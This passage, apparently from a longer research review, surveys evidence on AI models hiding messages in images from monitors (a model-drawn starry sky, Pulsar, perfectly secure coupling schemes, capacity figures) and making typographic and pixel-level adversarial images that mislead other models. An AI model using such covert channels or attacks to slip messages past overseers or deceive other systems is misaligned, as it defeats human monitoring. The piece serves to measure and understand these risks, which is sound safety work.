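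Karpov also tested whether models could secretly solve one problem while appearing to answer a different question. An attempt counted as a success only if the hidden answer was right, the monitor missed it, and the model failed the same problem both when it answered immediately and when it first printed 400 dots. Five models tried up to four kinds of problem. The success rate was zero for most combinations of model and problem, and never exceeded 11 per cent. Fable didn't have to work anything out in secret, because it already had the sentence and only needed to place it, yet sceptics sometimes cite results like Karpov's against hidden messages in general.

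### Newer models and unequal readers

The best performer in NEST is now an old model. Karpov had also switched off internal reasoning where possible, while Fable drew at maximum effort. Average accuracy on the digit task rose within the Claude Opus family, from 43 per cent for Opus 4 to 55 per cent for Opus 4.5. Newer models didn't always score higher, partly because some refused. GPT-5.2 refused in about half its trials, and Claude Opus 4.7 refused during a preliminary test and was left out of the rest. A low score in such experiments can therefore reflect a model's safety training rather than its ability.

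The most recent of these text experiments, in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, used three smaller models, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers gave all three the same 158 texts, almost all written by Gemini, and the general encoding rule. The rule didn't specify how the code should appear in the text, and Gemini had used word lengths. In a result that should worry sceptics, Gemini recovered 157 of the messages, GPT-5.4-mini 19 and Haiku one.

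Haiku mainly had trouble finding the code. On a separate sample of 72 of Gemini's texts, it recovered five messages at first and 57 after the researchers explained how to extract the symbols. GPT-5.4-mini improved less, from 16 to 30. So a monitor can know the general rule and still miss nearly every message because it doesn't think of the feature the sender used. Gemini's habit worked rather like a key that nobody had agreed on. Astra could read Fable's pictures, so they didn't rely on such a habit, but another model or prompt might produce pictures that do. The natural precaution is to include a copy of the sender among the monitors.

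Gemini's near-perfect score may overstate how accurately it reads the hidden messages. The researchers changed one character of the hidden message in 58 texts, and Gemini still returned the original message for 44 of them. When they replaced the whole message in another 49 texts, it returned the new one 48 times. It evidently reads the code, but it also corrects what it reads towards something more plausible. A reader of Fable's pictures might do the same, so a perfectly recovered sentence doesn't prove that Fable placed every star correctly.

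### From text to pictures

The argument about keys applies to any medium, because it concerns what the receiver knows and the monitor doesn't. Knowing where to look probably matters for images too. Haiku did much better once someone explained which feature to examine, and the X user's experience with the starry lake suggests that models need similar help with pictures.

The trouble that models had hiding 16 digits in text is a poor guide to how much they could hide in a drawing. Each symbol hidden in text restricts the wording of a passage that also has to make sense and answer the question, whereas a star can sit almost anywhere in the sky without spoiling the picture. Eight digits amount to at most about 27 bits (8 × log₂ 10), compared with up to 190 bits for Fable's 40 stars.

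The monitor's 1-in-100 detection rate doesn't apply to pictures either, and it is hard to say whether the rate would rise or fall. A picture has many more features to check than a short answer about coffee, which favours the sender. But a program can measure a picture precisely, and the even spacing that let Astra read Fable's stars exactly is also the easiest feature for it to find.

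## The case for measuring how much an image can hide

The drawing experiment measured what Fable came up with when nobody gave it a method. People who hold the third view think this is the wrong thing to measure, because an agent that can install and run published software can hide whatever that software can hide, whether or not it could have invented the method.

On this view, an image could hide more than the 190 bits in Fable's starry sky, which reflect only one scheme. If Fable had also used four sizes of star, the same 40 stars could have carried 80 more bits (40 × log₂ 4). The file format doesn't limit capacity much either, since existing tools can turn any pixel image into SVG at any level of detail, as *Multimodal Thinking with Renderable Programs* (2026) points out. It is less clear how much of that detail survives when software turns the file back into pixels, which *Rethinking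 Visual Provenance* (2026) lists as an open question.

A capacity figure means little without stated limits on errors and detection. A picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels contains three million color values, and the last binary digit of each can carry data without visibly changing the picture. But overwriting those digits changes how often each value occurs, which *Approximate Gaussian Mapping for Generative Image Steganography* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) notes can be revealed by a chi-square test, a basic statistical check. The picture can therefore hide three million bits from a monitor that only looks at it, but far fewer from one that runs the test.

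### Replacing randomness with a message

Generated pictures suit steganography because a generator already makes random choices. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture remains. In Stable Diffusion, a widely used generator, the noise is a grid of 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 numbers drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. *Provably Secure Covert Messaging Using Image-based Diffusion Processes* (Bauer, Bao and Bindschaedler, 2025) explains that the noise and the prompt together determine the picture. A receiver with the same model can run the process backwards and recover roughly the same numbers.

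A sender can therefore use a payload in place of some of the randomness. In a simple version, the sender encrypts the payload, which makes its 0s and 1s look like coin flips. For each bit, the software draws a number from the bell curve as usual, then makes it negative for a 0 and positive for a 1. Half of these numbers are negative, as in ordinary noise, so the noise and the pictures made from it follow the same distributions as before.

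A monitor with the same model can also run the process backwards and read the signs, but without the key they look random, just as they would for a picture with no hidden message. By contrast, anyone who measures Fable's stars can read the English text they encode.

### What perfect security requires

Coin flips are easy to replace because both outcomes are equally likely. The lighthouse whose lamp is normally lit nine times in ten is harder, because an evenly mixed payload would leave it dark too often. Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues (2022), in *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling*, solved the general problem with a coupling. This is a table of joint probabilities whose row totals match the encrypted payload and whose column totals match ordinary pictures. For one payload bit and one lamp, the best table is:

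| | Lamp lit | Lamp unlit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payload bit is 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Payload bit is 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |

The sender always draws the lamp lit for a 0 and draws it lit four times in five for a 1. The lamp is then lit in 90 per cent of drawings, as usual, so Cachin's D is zero. But the receiver learns very little from a lit lamp, and each drawing carries only about 0.11 bits on average.

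Schroeder de Witt and colleagues proved that a scheme is perfectly secure if and only if it comes from a coupling. They also proved that the most informative perfectly secure scheme uses the coupling with the lowest joint entropy. With X as the encrypted payload, S as the picture and H as entropy, the information that the picture carries is

I(X; S) = H(X) + H(S) − H(X, S).

Encryption fixes the first term and perfect security fixes the second, so the sender can gain only by minimizing the third.

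Encoding many bits together lets each drawing carry much more of the message. A block of 20 bits has about a million possible values. The sender and receiver can assign nine-tenths of them to a lit lamp and one-tenth to an unlit lamp, then divide the remaining values in the same way after each drawing. Each drawing carries about 0.47 bits, which is all the randomness in whether the lamp is lit. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues used blocks of up to 20 bits. Finding the best coupling exactly would take too much computation, so their algorithm uses an approximation that still keeps the totals right.

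They tested it on text and speech models and on Image Transformer, which generates 32-by-32-pixel pictures. The payloads were 80 bits long, and the measured difference between message-carrying and ordinary output was no larger than the computer's rounding error. Wang and Moulin's earlier *Perfectly Secure Steganography* had shown that perfect security can allow a useful rate of communication, but it assumed that the elements of the cover were independent, which neighbouring pixels are not. The newer method is slow. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) accepts the proof but judges the method hard to use in practice with a language model's full vocabulary.

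The proof makes the strong assumptions that the sender, receiver and monitor all know the exact probabilities of ordinary pictures, and that the sender and receiver already share a secret key. It also assumes that the monitor only watches and that the picture arrives unchanged. In engineered systems, the sender and receiver may need to share even more. *Secret-Stego Dissimilarity as a Design Axis* (2026) describes a method for hiding one picture inside another in which the receiver needs the sender's prompt, random seed, model components and settings.

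"Ordinary pictures" here means ordinary output from the same generator. A generated picture of a church could be perfectly secure in this sense and still look odd in an exchange where nobody else posts generated pictures. Fridrich says in a Quanta article reprinted by Scientific American, "Everything depends on what will be typical."

### How many bits a picture carries

The often-repeated figure of hundreds of bytes per image comes from Pulsar, a program that hides data in the random choices of a diffusion model. In 2024 its developers reported averages of about 275 to 542 bytes, depending on the model. Jois and colleagues used Pulsar's public code to build Assemblage, a system for getting messages past censors, and measured averages of 369 bytes for pictures of cats and 618 for places of worship.

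They also sent 300 random English words, which compressed to about 1,330 bytes. The message took four pictures of places of worship, plus two spares in case some went missing. A laptop needed less than 90 seconds to make the pictures and less than 30 to read the message. With pictures of cats, it took 13 plus seven spares.

These numbers fall to zero if a website compresses the picture too much. Assemblage worked on six of the eight platforms that Jois and colleagues tried, and failed on WeChat and Rednote. On Discord, receivers who used the browser's "save image" command often got a shrunken copy with no readable message, while Discord's own download button gave them the original.

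*ASIR*, a more recent method, hides 65,536 bits with 99 per cent accuracy when the diffusion model works directly on pixels, and 16,384 bits with the same accuracy when it works on a compressed representation, as Stable Diffusion does. If that accuracy means one bit in 100 is wrong at random, a 200-bit sentence would arrive intact only about 13 per cent of the time (0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). Error correction can fix this. In theory it would use only about 8 per cent of the capacity, leaving roughly 60,000 bits in the larger case.

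Xu and colleagues found that models that work directly on pixels can hide more data when the file arrives unaltered, while data hidden by models that use a compressed representation survives more damage and is harder to detect. PSyDUCK, a method from Schroeder de Witt's group, tries to get around the limited space in the starting noise by hiding data in the later denoising steps.

Published capacities also need checking. Xu and colleagues warn that some earlier papers counted payload in 32-bit numbers, although an ordinary image file stores only eight bits for each colour value. Another figure seems to be wrong. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues estimate that 30 seconds of generated voicemail could hide 225 kilobytes, and Scientific American repeats this. But their speech model averages 0.35 bits of randomness per step and takes 24,000 steps per second of audio, so 30 seconds contain only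 252,000 bits, or about 32 kilobytes. The estimate would fit within that limit if it were in kilobits.

Detection limits are even harder to compare than payloads because they depend on the monitor. *ASIR*'s pictures got past neural-network detectors, but a different monitor might do better. *When Do Covert Channels Emerge?* (Ge-Wang, Nagar and Yang) found that detection in images shared by agents ranged from near chance to near perfect, depending on what information the monitor had.

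### A scheme that a model helps to fill in

*Towards Universal and Lightweight Coverless Image Steganography with Multimodal Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper from the Findings track of the computer vision conference CVPR, describes a method that falls between Fable's drawings and the engineered diffusion methods. It stores a message in what a picture shows. A multimodal model receives a theme, such as "anime character", and lists six features with eight options each. Each choice among eight options encodes three bits, so a picture carries 6 × 3 = 18 bits.

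In the paper's example, red eyes stand for 010, a ninja outfit for 000, headphones for 101, a fantasy village for 011, a ponytail for 110 and a confident standing pose for 100. The sender asks an image generator for a character with all six features, and the receiver decodes the image as 010000101011110100. The researchers tried this with commercial generators such as Midjourney V7 and GPT-4o. The method needs no access to a generator's noise, and it should survive considerable compression because the features remain recognizable in a blurry image.

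People designed most of this, and the paper describes the model as serving "only as an auxiliary tool". People decided to use visible features, wrote the rules for choosing them (options must look very different, and facial expression and lighting are not allowed), and devised the conversion to bits and the key that shuffles it. The model names the features and options, then reads the finished pictures. Only 51 per cent of pictures came out right the first time. If the model finds a wrong feature, the software strengthens the request and tries again, adding written words to the picture if necessary.

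The sender and receiver each generate the list of features, and the two lists must match exactly. A small Qwen model produced the same list in all 100 attempts. A larger one deviated from its usual list in 3.1 per cent of 1,000 attempts, which the researchers fixed by generating ten lists and taking a vote. Qwen3-VL-Plus, which is larger still, gave a different list every time, and even with more elaborate voting it was consistent in only about 90 per cent of trials. A more capable model can therefore be worse at reproducing the same list.

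The capacities differ enormously:

| Method | Who devised the scheme | Bits per picture | Compared with the starry sky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature lists | People, with details from a model | 18 | 0.09 times |
| Fable's starry sky | Fable | up to 190 | 1 |
| Assemblage (Jois and colleagues) | People | about 2,900 to 4,900 on average | 16 to 26 times |
| *ASIR*, compressed representation | People | up to 16,384, at 99% accuracy | 86 times |
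| *ASIR*, pixels | People | up to 65,536, at 99% accuracy | 345 times |

### Having the software and using it well

One objection is that capacity is only an upper bound on what an agent could hide with a given tool. Measuring it doesn't show whether the agent would find the tool, choose it or use it correctly. In all of these experiments, people chose the method and set it up.

Finding the software is probably the easiest part. *Artifact for "Pulsar"* (2024) is a public download of about 350 megabytes, and Schroeder de Witt and colleagues have published their code. An agent with internet access and a programming tool could plausibly install either.

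It is less certain that a model would choose Pulsar, which would often be the wrong choice because the receiver needs a key. A receiver without one can still read a message encoded in the heights of a row of buildings. The drawing experiment can't show which method Fable would prefer, because the researchers asked for SVG and the reader had no key. Using the software could also expose the sender. Oxford Sparks' *New breakthrough enables perfectly secure digital communications* warns that someone might detect a steganography app on a user's phone even if the messages are perfectly hidden. A log of an agent's commands could similarly reveal that it had used Pulsar.

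The need for correct use is the strongest part of the reply, because even researchers have got this wrong. Bauer and colleagues examined an earlier scheme that hid messages in a diffusion model's starting noise and produced realistic pictures. The scheme changed the distribution of the noise, and a monitor that ran the generator backwards could detect the messages almost every time. An agent that downloaded the scheme and judged it by how the pictures looked would not know that its messages could be detected.

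*Your Secrets Are Showing* (2026) reports similar weaknesses in neural networks that hide pictures inside other pictures. In two systems that each hid two secret pictures in one cover picture, an attack exposed the main content of the first secret but not the second.

Even a secure scheme fails if the sender reuses a key meant for one message. Suppose an agent encrypts two 40-character messages by combining each with the same string of random bits. In ASCII, the usual code for plain English text, the first of every eight bits is 0, so the two encrypted messages would agree at all 40 of those positions. This would happen by chance only about once in a trillion times (2⁻⁴⁰). A monitor that recovered the bits from both pictures could therefore detect the reuse without having the key or guessing the messages.

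How much an agent can hide also depends on its tools. An agent that can run its own diffusion model might get close to the published capacities. But one that can only send text prompts to a commercial generator can't control the noise, so 18 bits per image is a more realistic guide than 65,536.

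## Whether models can make images that mislead other models

A model could be good at hiding messages in images and bad at making adversarial images, or the reverse. An adversarial image succeeds only if the target model gives a wrong answer about the picture, so making one requires some idea of what that model gets wrong. Hiding a sentence instead requires a code that a willing reader can work out.

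Errors are harder to interpret than recovered messages, because models often misread ordinary pictures. *SceneTAP* (Cao, Xing and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4o gave wrong answers for 15.8 per cent of the unaltered pictures. An evaluator therefore needs the error rate on unaltered pictures, and preferably also on carelessly altered ones, since any added text may distract a model or cover something important.

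### Misleading words and small pixel changes

One kind of adversarial image, called a typographic attack, contains misleading text. For example, a model given a picture of a clock next to a sticky note that says "taxi" answers that the picture shows a taxi. Making such a picture requires only a photo editor and well-chosen words.

The other kind changes the pixels by amounts too small to see. Communications of the ACM's *When Images Fool AI Models* mentions a well-known panda that a model took for a gibbon after researchers added a pattern of noise. If f is the victim, x the original picture and y the right answer, the attacker wants a change δ such that

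f(x + δ) ≠ y, with no colour value changing by more than ε.

A common limit for ε is 8 of the 255 possible steps.

Such small changes have an effect only if they nearly all push the victim the same way. Suppose a picture has n colour values, each with the same small influence on the answer. If every change has the right sign, the effects add up to n units, but if the signs are random, most cancel and leave about √n. With three million colour values, a guessed pattern would be about 1,700 times weaker than the right one.

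The right signs come from the gradient, which gives the direction in which changing each colour value moves the victim's answer. In practice, an attacker needs code to obtain it. An attacker with the victim's weights can calculate it directly. An attacker without them can estimate it by sending the victim many altered pictures, or calculate it on a similar public model and hope that the result also works on the victim.

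Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took the last approach in *One Attack to Fool Them All*. They optimised pictures on three public models, without querying the target models, so that each picture would be mistaken for a different scene. The attack succeeded 77.1 per cent of the time on average across ten leading commercial models, with rates of 77.2 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 81.6 per cent for Claude 4.6. Two earlier methods using the same public models reached 36.2 and 44.0 per cent. Longer reasoning did not reliably protect the target models.

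These figures show that current models are easy to mislead, but the attack is pipeline-devised, meaning that researchers designed the method and their software determined what would mislead the victim. In a model-devised attack, the attacking model works that out. Most experiments with models as attackers combine the two approaches.

### When a model chooses the words

In *Vision-LLMs Can Fool Themselves with Self-Generated Typographic Attacks* (2024), Qraitem, Tasnim and colleagues describe an early attack devised largely by a model. They prompted GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images, to recommend the text that would most confuse it. It produced a wrong label and a sentence to make the label believable. For one old-looking car, it generated the label Audi and a description of the Audi as "re-imagining an old design for a modern era".

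The benchmark used up to 1,000 pictures from each of five collections, covering pets, cars, flowers, aircraft and food. The researchers added white strips above and below each picture and put the text there, so that it didn't cover any of the picture. The victim chose among the right label and the wrong labels that the attacks had produced. For comparison, the researchers also tried pasting in wrong labels chosen at random. The table shows the percentage of right answers, and the last column shows how many more percentage points the victim lost with GPT-4V's text than with a random label.

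| Victim | No text | Random label | GPT-4V's text | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 72.7 | 66.0 | 31.8 | 34.2 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 50.8 | 27.3 | 9.9 | 17.4 |
| InstructBLIP | 60.2 | 26.8 | 14.9 | 11.9 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 27.7 | 25.6 | 22.4 | 3.2 |
| Average | 52.9 | 36.4 | 19.7 | 16.7 |

The headline fall of "up to 33%" is the average loss of 33 percentage points, from 52.9% to 19.7%. About half of this loss also occurs with a random label, so GPT-4V's choice of text can explain only the other half.

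The text GPT-4V wrote to mislead itself also lowered the accuracy of the three other models. MiniGPT-4's accuracy fell the least, probably because it is bad at reading text in images. The extra drop compared with random labels was largest for GPT-4V. But random labels had already cut the accuracy of LLaVA and InstructBLIP by about half, leaving less room for a further drop, so the difference may not show that GPT-4V could identify its own weaknesses.

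GPT-4V made the attack more effective. Its text reduced GPT-4V's accuracy to 31.8 per cent, while text from a language model given the same request without the picture reduced it only to 58.1 per cent. The sentence also had to fit the picture, since one written for a different picture affected GPT-4V about as little as no sentence at all. The other models attacked did worse with a mismatched sentence than with none, so part of their extra loss of accuracy may come from having more text to read.

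Choosing a confusing label takes less ability. Qraitem and colleagues asked LLaVA which label was most similar to the right one, and its choices reduced average accuracy to 27.9 per cent. When they instead used CLIP, a simpler model that scores how well a caption matches a picture, to find the most similar label, its choices reduced accuracy to 25.9 per cent. *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models* (2025) searches datasets for misleading words and logos instead of asking a model to suggest them. The words and logos it found for one model kept up to 90 per cent of their effect on another.

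In Qraitem's experiment, the researchers rather than the model pasted the captions onto the images. That matters little today, since a model that writes SVG or runs Python can easily add a caption. A more serious limitation is that anyone who looked at the picture would have noticed the captions.

### Fitting the words into the scene

Cao and colleagues tried to make the misleading text look like a natural part of the scene. GPT-4o chose the words and a surface for them, such as a wall or a sign, then wrote a caption for a separate image generator that drew them there. When GPT-4o was tested on the resulting images, its error rate rose from 15.8 to 33.8 per cent. If none of its original mistakes became right answers, the text misled it on about 21 per cent of the questions it would otherwise have got right (18.0/84.2).

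Most of the increase in errors depended on the procedure that Cao and colleagues built around GPT-4o. They gave it the question, the right answer and a map of the objects in the picture, along with detailed instructions on choosing words and surfaces, and prompted it to revise its plan. They also tried a simpler version for open-ended questions, in which ChatGPT supplied a wrong answer without that guidance and they put it in the middle of the picture. Across four victim models, the simpler version raised the average error rate only from 47.2 to 47.9 per cent, while the full procedure raised it to 62.1 per cent.

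The text was still not very well hidden. Depending on the type of question, ChatGPT gave it between 4.7 and 6.1 out of 10 for how naturally it fitted the scene. Text in the middle of the picture scored at most 3.3.

### How later models fare

Newer models seem much harder to mislead about everyday objects. In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) took 1,162 photographs of objects beside sticky notes with unrelated words on them, and asked models to choose between the object and the word. GPT-4o's accuracy was 2.7 percentage points lower than on the same pictures without the words, and Claude Sonnet 4's was 8.2 points lower. The drop was 40.9 points for a 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA.

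But unrelated words are a weak test. In the earlier benchmark, random labels lowered GPT-4V's score by only 6.7 points, while text it had written itself lowered the score by 40.9. The small losses in *SCAM* therefore don't show that GPT-4o or Sonnet 4 would resist text that a capable model had written for each picture.

The results are very different when the picture doesn't make the answer clear. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Typographic Attack Against VLM-based AI-generated Image Detection*, asked models whether pictures were real photographs or AI-generated. They counted only pictures that the model had judged correctly without added text. On one of their two datasets, when the added text was a file path containing the wrong verdict, GPT-5.4 called 79.5 per cent of real photographs fake and Claude Sonnet 5 called 97.4 per cent fake. With random words, the rates were 6.7 and 8.9 per cent,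 so the meaning of the text mattered far more than its presence.

On the same dataset, GPT-5.4 had recognised only 49 per cent of the AI-generated pictures without added text, and Sonnet 5 only 42 per cent. They evidently couldn't tell much from the pixels, and a file path might be real evidence. A clock is easy to recognise even with a misleading sticky note on it. The attacks usually worked better when models used reasoning, as they did in 42 of 48 comparisons among models that Lee and colleagues tested with and without it. The difficulty of the pictures may also explain this, because a model that reasons for longer about an unclear picture has more opportunity to build the text into its argument.

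The wording of the question also affects how easily an image misleads a model. *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* (Cheng, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) tested models on images containing randomly chosen wrong answers, and reports that fuller prompts reduced the average loss in performance from 42.07 to 13.90 per cent. A success rate for a misleading image therefore means little without the question the model was asked.

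In the studies that tested newer victim models, people chose the words. In the studies where a model chose them, the attackers were GPT-4V and GPT-4o, which are now old. A current model would probably choose better words, but these results can't show how much better.

### Agents that write the code

For pixel changes, the best evidence about models as attackers comes from a benchmark of language-model agents that write and run programs. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) contains 75 implementations of defences meant to stop adversarial images, 51 from real research code and 24 tidy versions from a self-study course. The agent received a defence's source code and 1,000 images, and had to produce altered copies within a fixed limit on the changes. It succeeded if the defended model's accuracy fell below half its original level.

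General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. The researchers then built an agent that divided the task into four steps a human expert would take. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this agent got 31 of the 51 real defences to run in a usable form, obtained gradients for 22, made a simple one-step attack work on 13, and extended it to a full attack that broke 11.

The model wrote the code, but the plan and the standard attack methods came from people. Models seem to have struggled more with messy and outdated software than with a lack of ideas. Giving them a published attack on the same defence didn't significantly help. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the models kept calling functions that this version didn't have.

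Scores rose quickly even within 2025. In the final version of the benchmark paper, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 broke 30 per cent of the real defences, compared with 13 per cent for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two were almost equal on the course exercises, at 79 and 75 per cent. A combination of agents broke 37 per cent of the real defences and 87 per cent of the exercises. Models have become much better at programming since then, so a late-2026 model would probably score far higher.

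The agents attacked image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of categories, and had the classifiers' full code. Misleading a commercial multimodal model, whose weights are secret, is a different task. Nie and colleagues showed that it is possible and published their code, so an agent might be able to do it by running that code. The model would then be choosing to run a pipeline-devised attack, much as an agent might install Pulsar to hide a message. There is little direct evidence on whether agents can do this. *DarkLLM* (2026) observes that researchers have mostly used language models to write adversarial text, not to alter pixels.

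### Asking an image generator

Researchers do not appear to have published a test of whether native image generators, multimodal models that produce images themselves, can make adversarial images on request. The closest work is *MAGIC* (2024), in which a language model writes prompts for Stable Diffusion. The goal is a patch that an object detector confidently assigns to a particular category but people take for abstract art. The language model has to predict what kind of picture would do this, while Stable Diffusion only generates what the prompt describes.

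Some training methods use a model's own pictures to mislead it. In *UniGame* (2025), a model that both draws and interprets pictures produces images that confuse its interpreting half, but a separately trained component steers the drawing towards errors. *Mutually Adversarial Self-Training with Evolving Data for Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) keeps the generated pictures that the same model misreads and trains on them. Because the training procedure selects these pictures, a model that misreads five of the 100 pictures it draws will supply five misleading ones, even if it can't make one on request.

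A native generator could probably produce a typographic attack if someone supplied the words. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) used an image editor to add text to 5,000 photographs in forms such as neon signs, street signs and engraved metal plates. Making small pixel changes that mislead a model would be much harder, because the generator would have to choose the right direction for millions of tiny shifts without calculating a gradient.

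## Whether a model can tell if its hidden message worked

A model that can judge whether its hidden messages are readable can discard failed pictures and try again, so more of its messages will get through. Even mediocre judgement would help. Suppose 78 per cent of a model's pictures are readable, which was the rate when Fable read its own 50, and the model rejects 80 per cent of its bad pictures but also 20 per cent of its good ones. Out of 100 pictures, it would keep about 62 good ones and 4 bad ones, so about 93 per cent of the pictures it sent would be readable. It would have to draw an average of about one and a half pictures for each one it sent.

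Some image models already check their own pictures for ordinary purposes. *MODUS* (2026) describes a model that draws several pictures for one request, tries to locate the requested objects in each, and keeps the picture where it locates them with the most confidence. But a model that can detect a failure may still be unable to identify what to change. In *Reversing the Flow* (2026), a model that both draws and interprets images had to choose edits that would help it answer questions about a picture. It wrote plausible instructions but couldn't reliably identify which edits would help.

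### Three judgements about one picture

The sender has to judge whether it encoded the payload correctly, whether the receiver will recover it, and whether a person or monitor will notice it. The answers can differ for the same picture.

In Fable's starry lake, the encoding is correct if every star sits at the height that the rule gives for its letter, which can be checked with arithmetic. A correct encoding doesn't guarantee that a particular receiver will recover the message, because that also depends on the receiver's ability. Astra read at least five messages that Fable missed. Whether anyone notices that the picture hides a message depends on how closely they look, what tools they have and what ordinary pictures they compare it with.

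Making a hidden message easier to recover can make it less secret. Larger stars, for example, are easier for the receiver to measure but may also attract attention. A sender's overall judgment that the picture "worked" could therefore be right about recovery and wrong about secrecy.

### What a fresh session can show

Kezin and colleagues gave each of Fable's pictures to a new session of the same model. This measures whether the new session can read the picture, which is only indirect evidence about what the sender knew. The score of 39 out of 50 would be the same whether the sender had expected all 50 to succeed or could have named the 11 failures in advance.

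A sender that can open new sessions could use them to rehearse, but this helps only if the rehearsal reader resembles the real one. Suppose Fable sends Astra only the 39 pictures that a new Fable session can read. If Astra reads all of them, its recovery rate rises from 88 to 100 per cent. But Astra could also have reached its total of 44 by missing six of the 39 and reading all 11 that Fable missed. In that unlikely case, rehearsing would lower Astra's rate to 85 per cent.

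A copy of the sender may also rate the picture too highly if the sender asks how good it is. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, analysed 1.29 million scored captions from 12 multimodal models and found that models tend to favour their own captions, and some also favour captions from related models. In *EduIllustrate* (2026), Gemini 3.0 Pro scored its own illustrated explanations at 88.8 per cent, while GPT-5 gave them 79.6. GPT-5 favoured itself more, scoring its own explanations 20.6 points higher than Gemini did. This bias matters more when the copy judges whether a picture looks innocent than when it reads a hidden sentence, because the reading is either right or wrong.

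### Scoring the sender's forecasts

A direct measure is to ask the sender for a probability for each of the three outcomes after it has drawn the picture but before anyone knows the result. The Brier score is the average squared error of these forecasts:

B = (1/N) · Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of pictures, fᵢ is the forecast for picture i, and oᵢ is 1 if the outcome happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum if the outcome happens and 0.81 if it doesn't.

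Suppose the receiver recovers 78 per cent of the messages and the sender forecasts 0.78 every time. Its score is

0.78 × (0.78 − 1)² + 0.22 × (0.78 − 0)² ≈ 0.172.

This sender's forecasts reflect how often its pictures work, but not which ones do. A sender must score below 0.172 to show that it can tell which pictures work. A sender that is certain every picture will succeed scores 0.22. The mediocre judge from the start of this section would score about 0.124 if it forecast 0.93 for the pictures it kept and 0.47 for those it rejected. With only 50 pictures, its advantage of 0.048 over the 0.172 baseline would have a standard error of about 0.027, so chance could hide it.

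The baseline is p(1 − p), where p is how often the outcome happens, so it differs between the three judgements. If a monitor flags one picture in 20, always forecasting 0.05 scores about 0.048. A score of 0.06 would therefore be worse than the baseline for detection, though it would be excellent for recovery in the example above.

The Brier score also combines errors in confidence with errors in ranking. A sender that forecasts 0.99 for every picture that succeeds and 0.95 for every one that fails would score about 0.199, worse than the baseline, because it is far too confident about the failures. But it ranks every success above every failure, so it could discard all the failures by rejecting forecasts below 0.97. AUROC measures ranking separately. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing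 and 1 is perfect.

### How well models forecast other work

No published study appears to have asked senders to predict whether a receiver will recover their hidden messages or whether anyone will notice them. The closest detailed evidence comes from programming. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult coding tasks. A separate agent running on the same model then estimated the chance of success from the task alone, after seeing the finished code, or after being told to look for bugs in that code. The last column shows the p(1 − p) baseline for each model.

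| Model | Tasks solved | Average forecast after seeing the code | Brier score, task alone | Brier score, finished code | Brier score, bug search | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.228 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.172 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.197 |

Every forecast did worse than the baseline, mainly because the models were far too confident. They were also poor at ranking successes above failures, with AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.64 in these three conditions. Seeing the finished code didn't clearly help. In one case, the agent's estimate rose from 45 per cent before the attempt to 82 per cent after it saw a plausible solution, which failed. A sender might likewise become too confident after seeing an attractive picture. Telling the agent to look for bugs made it less confident,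 but GPT-5.2 Codex lowered its forecasts about equally for good and bad code, so it became no better at telling them apart.

The forecasting agents couldn't run the code, whereas a sender can often run a program to decode its own picture. So these results are a better guide to how well a sender would predict other people's reactions than to how well it would check its own encoding. The models are also fairly old.

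Other results on models' forecasts of their own success are mixed. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models read descriptions of command-line tasks and estimated their chances before starting. All were overconfident, but to different degrees. On one benchmark, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that every model overestimated its success on 1,140 short programming tasks. More capable Claude models were better than weaker Claude models at ranking the tasks by their chance of success, but the GPT and Llama families showed no such trend.

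The wording of the question could also change a sender's forecast. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) asked models how confident they were in each of four answers, only one of which could be right. The four figures should have added up to 100 per cent, but they came to between 135 and 243 per cent when the answers appeared to come from the user, and between 198 and 315 per cent when they appeared to be the model's own. A sender might likewise be more confident that the same picture will work if the evaluator calls it "your picture".

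Multimodal models' confidence in their answers about images is also unreliable. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) tried six ways of asking models how sure they were, and some stayed highly confident in wrong answers with all six. A separate program may judge more reliably. *Pinocchio* (2026) trained one to predict when models make mistakes, then tested it on predicting whether generated pictures matched their prompts. Its AUROC was 0.736 without any training on pictures and 0.953 after adapting to them. A sender could use a similar program to reject pictures whose hidden messages would probably fail, but it would first need training on hidden messages that had succeeded and failed.

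### A model that tested its own figures

Steele (2026), in *Hiding Figures*, describes a single case in which a model repeatedly judged whether its own drawing concealed something, though there was no hidden message. Steele asked Claude Fable 5, an earlier version of the model in the drawing experiment, for two figures that a perceptron couldn't tell apart. A perceptron is a simple neural network that adds up features of a picture. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in the 1960s that if each feature covers only a small area, the network can't determine whether a figure is connected. Fable therefore had to draw a figure with one closed curve and a figure with two, and make the figures look alike until someone traced them.

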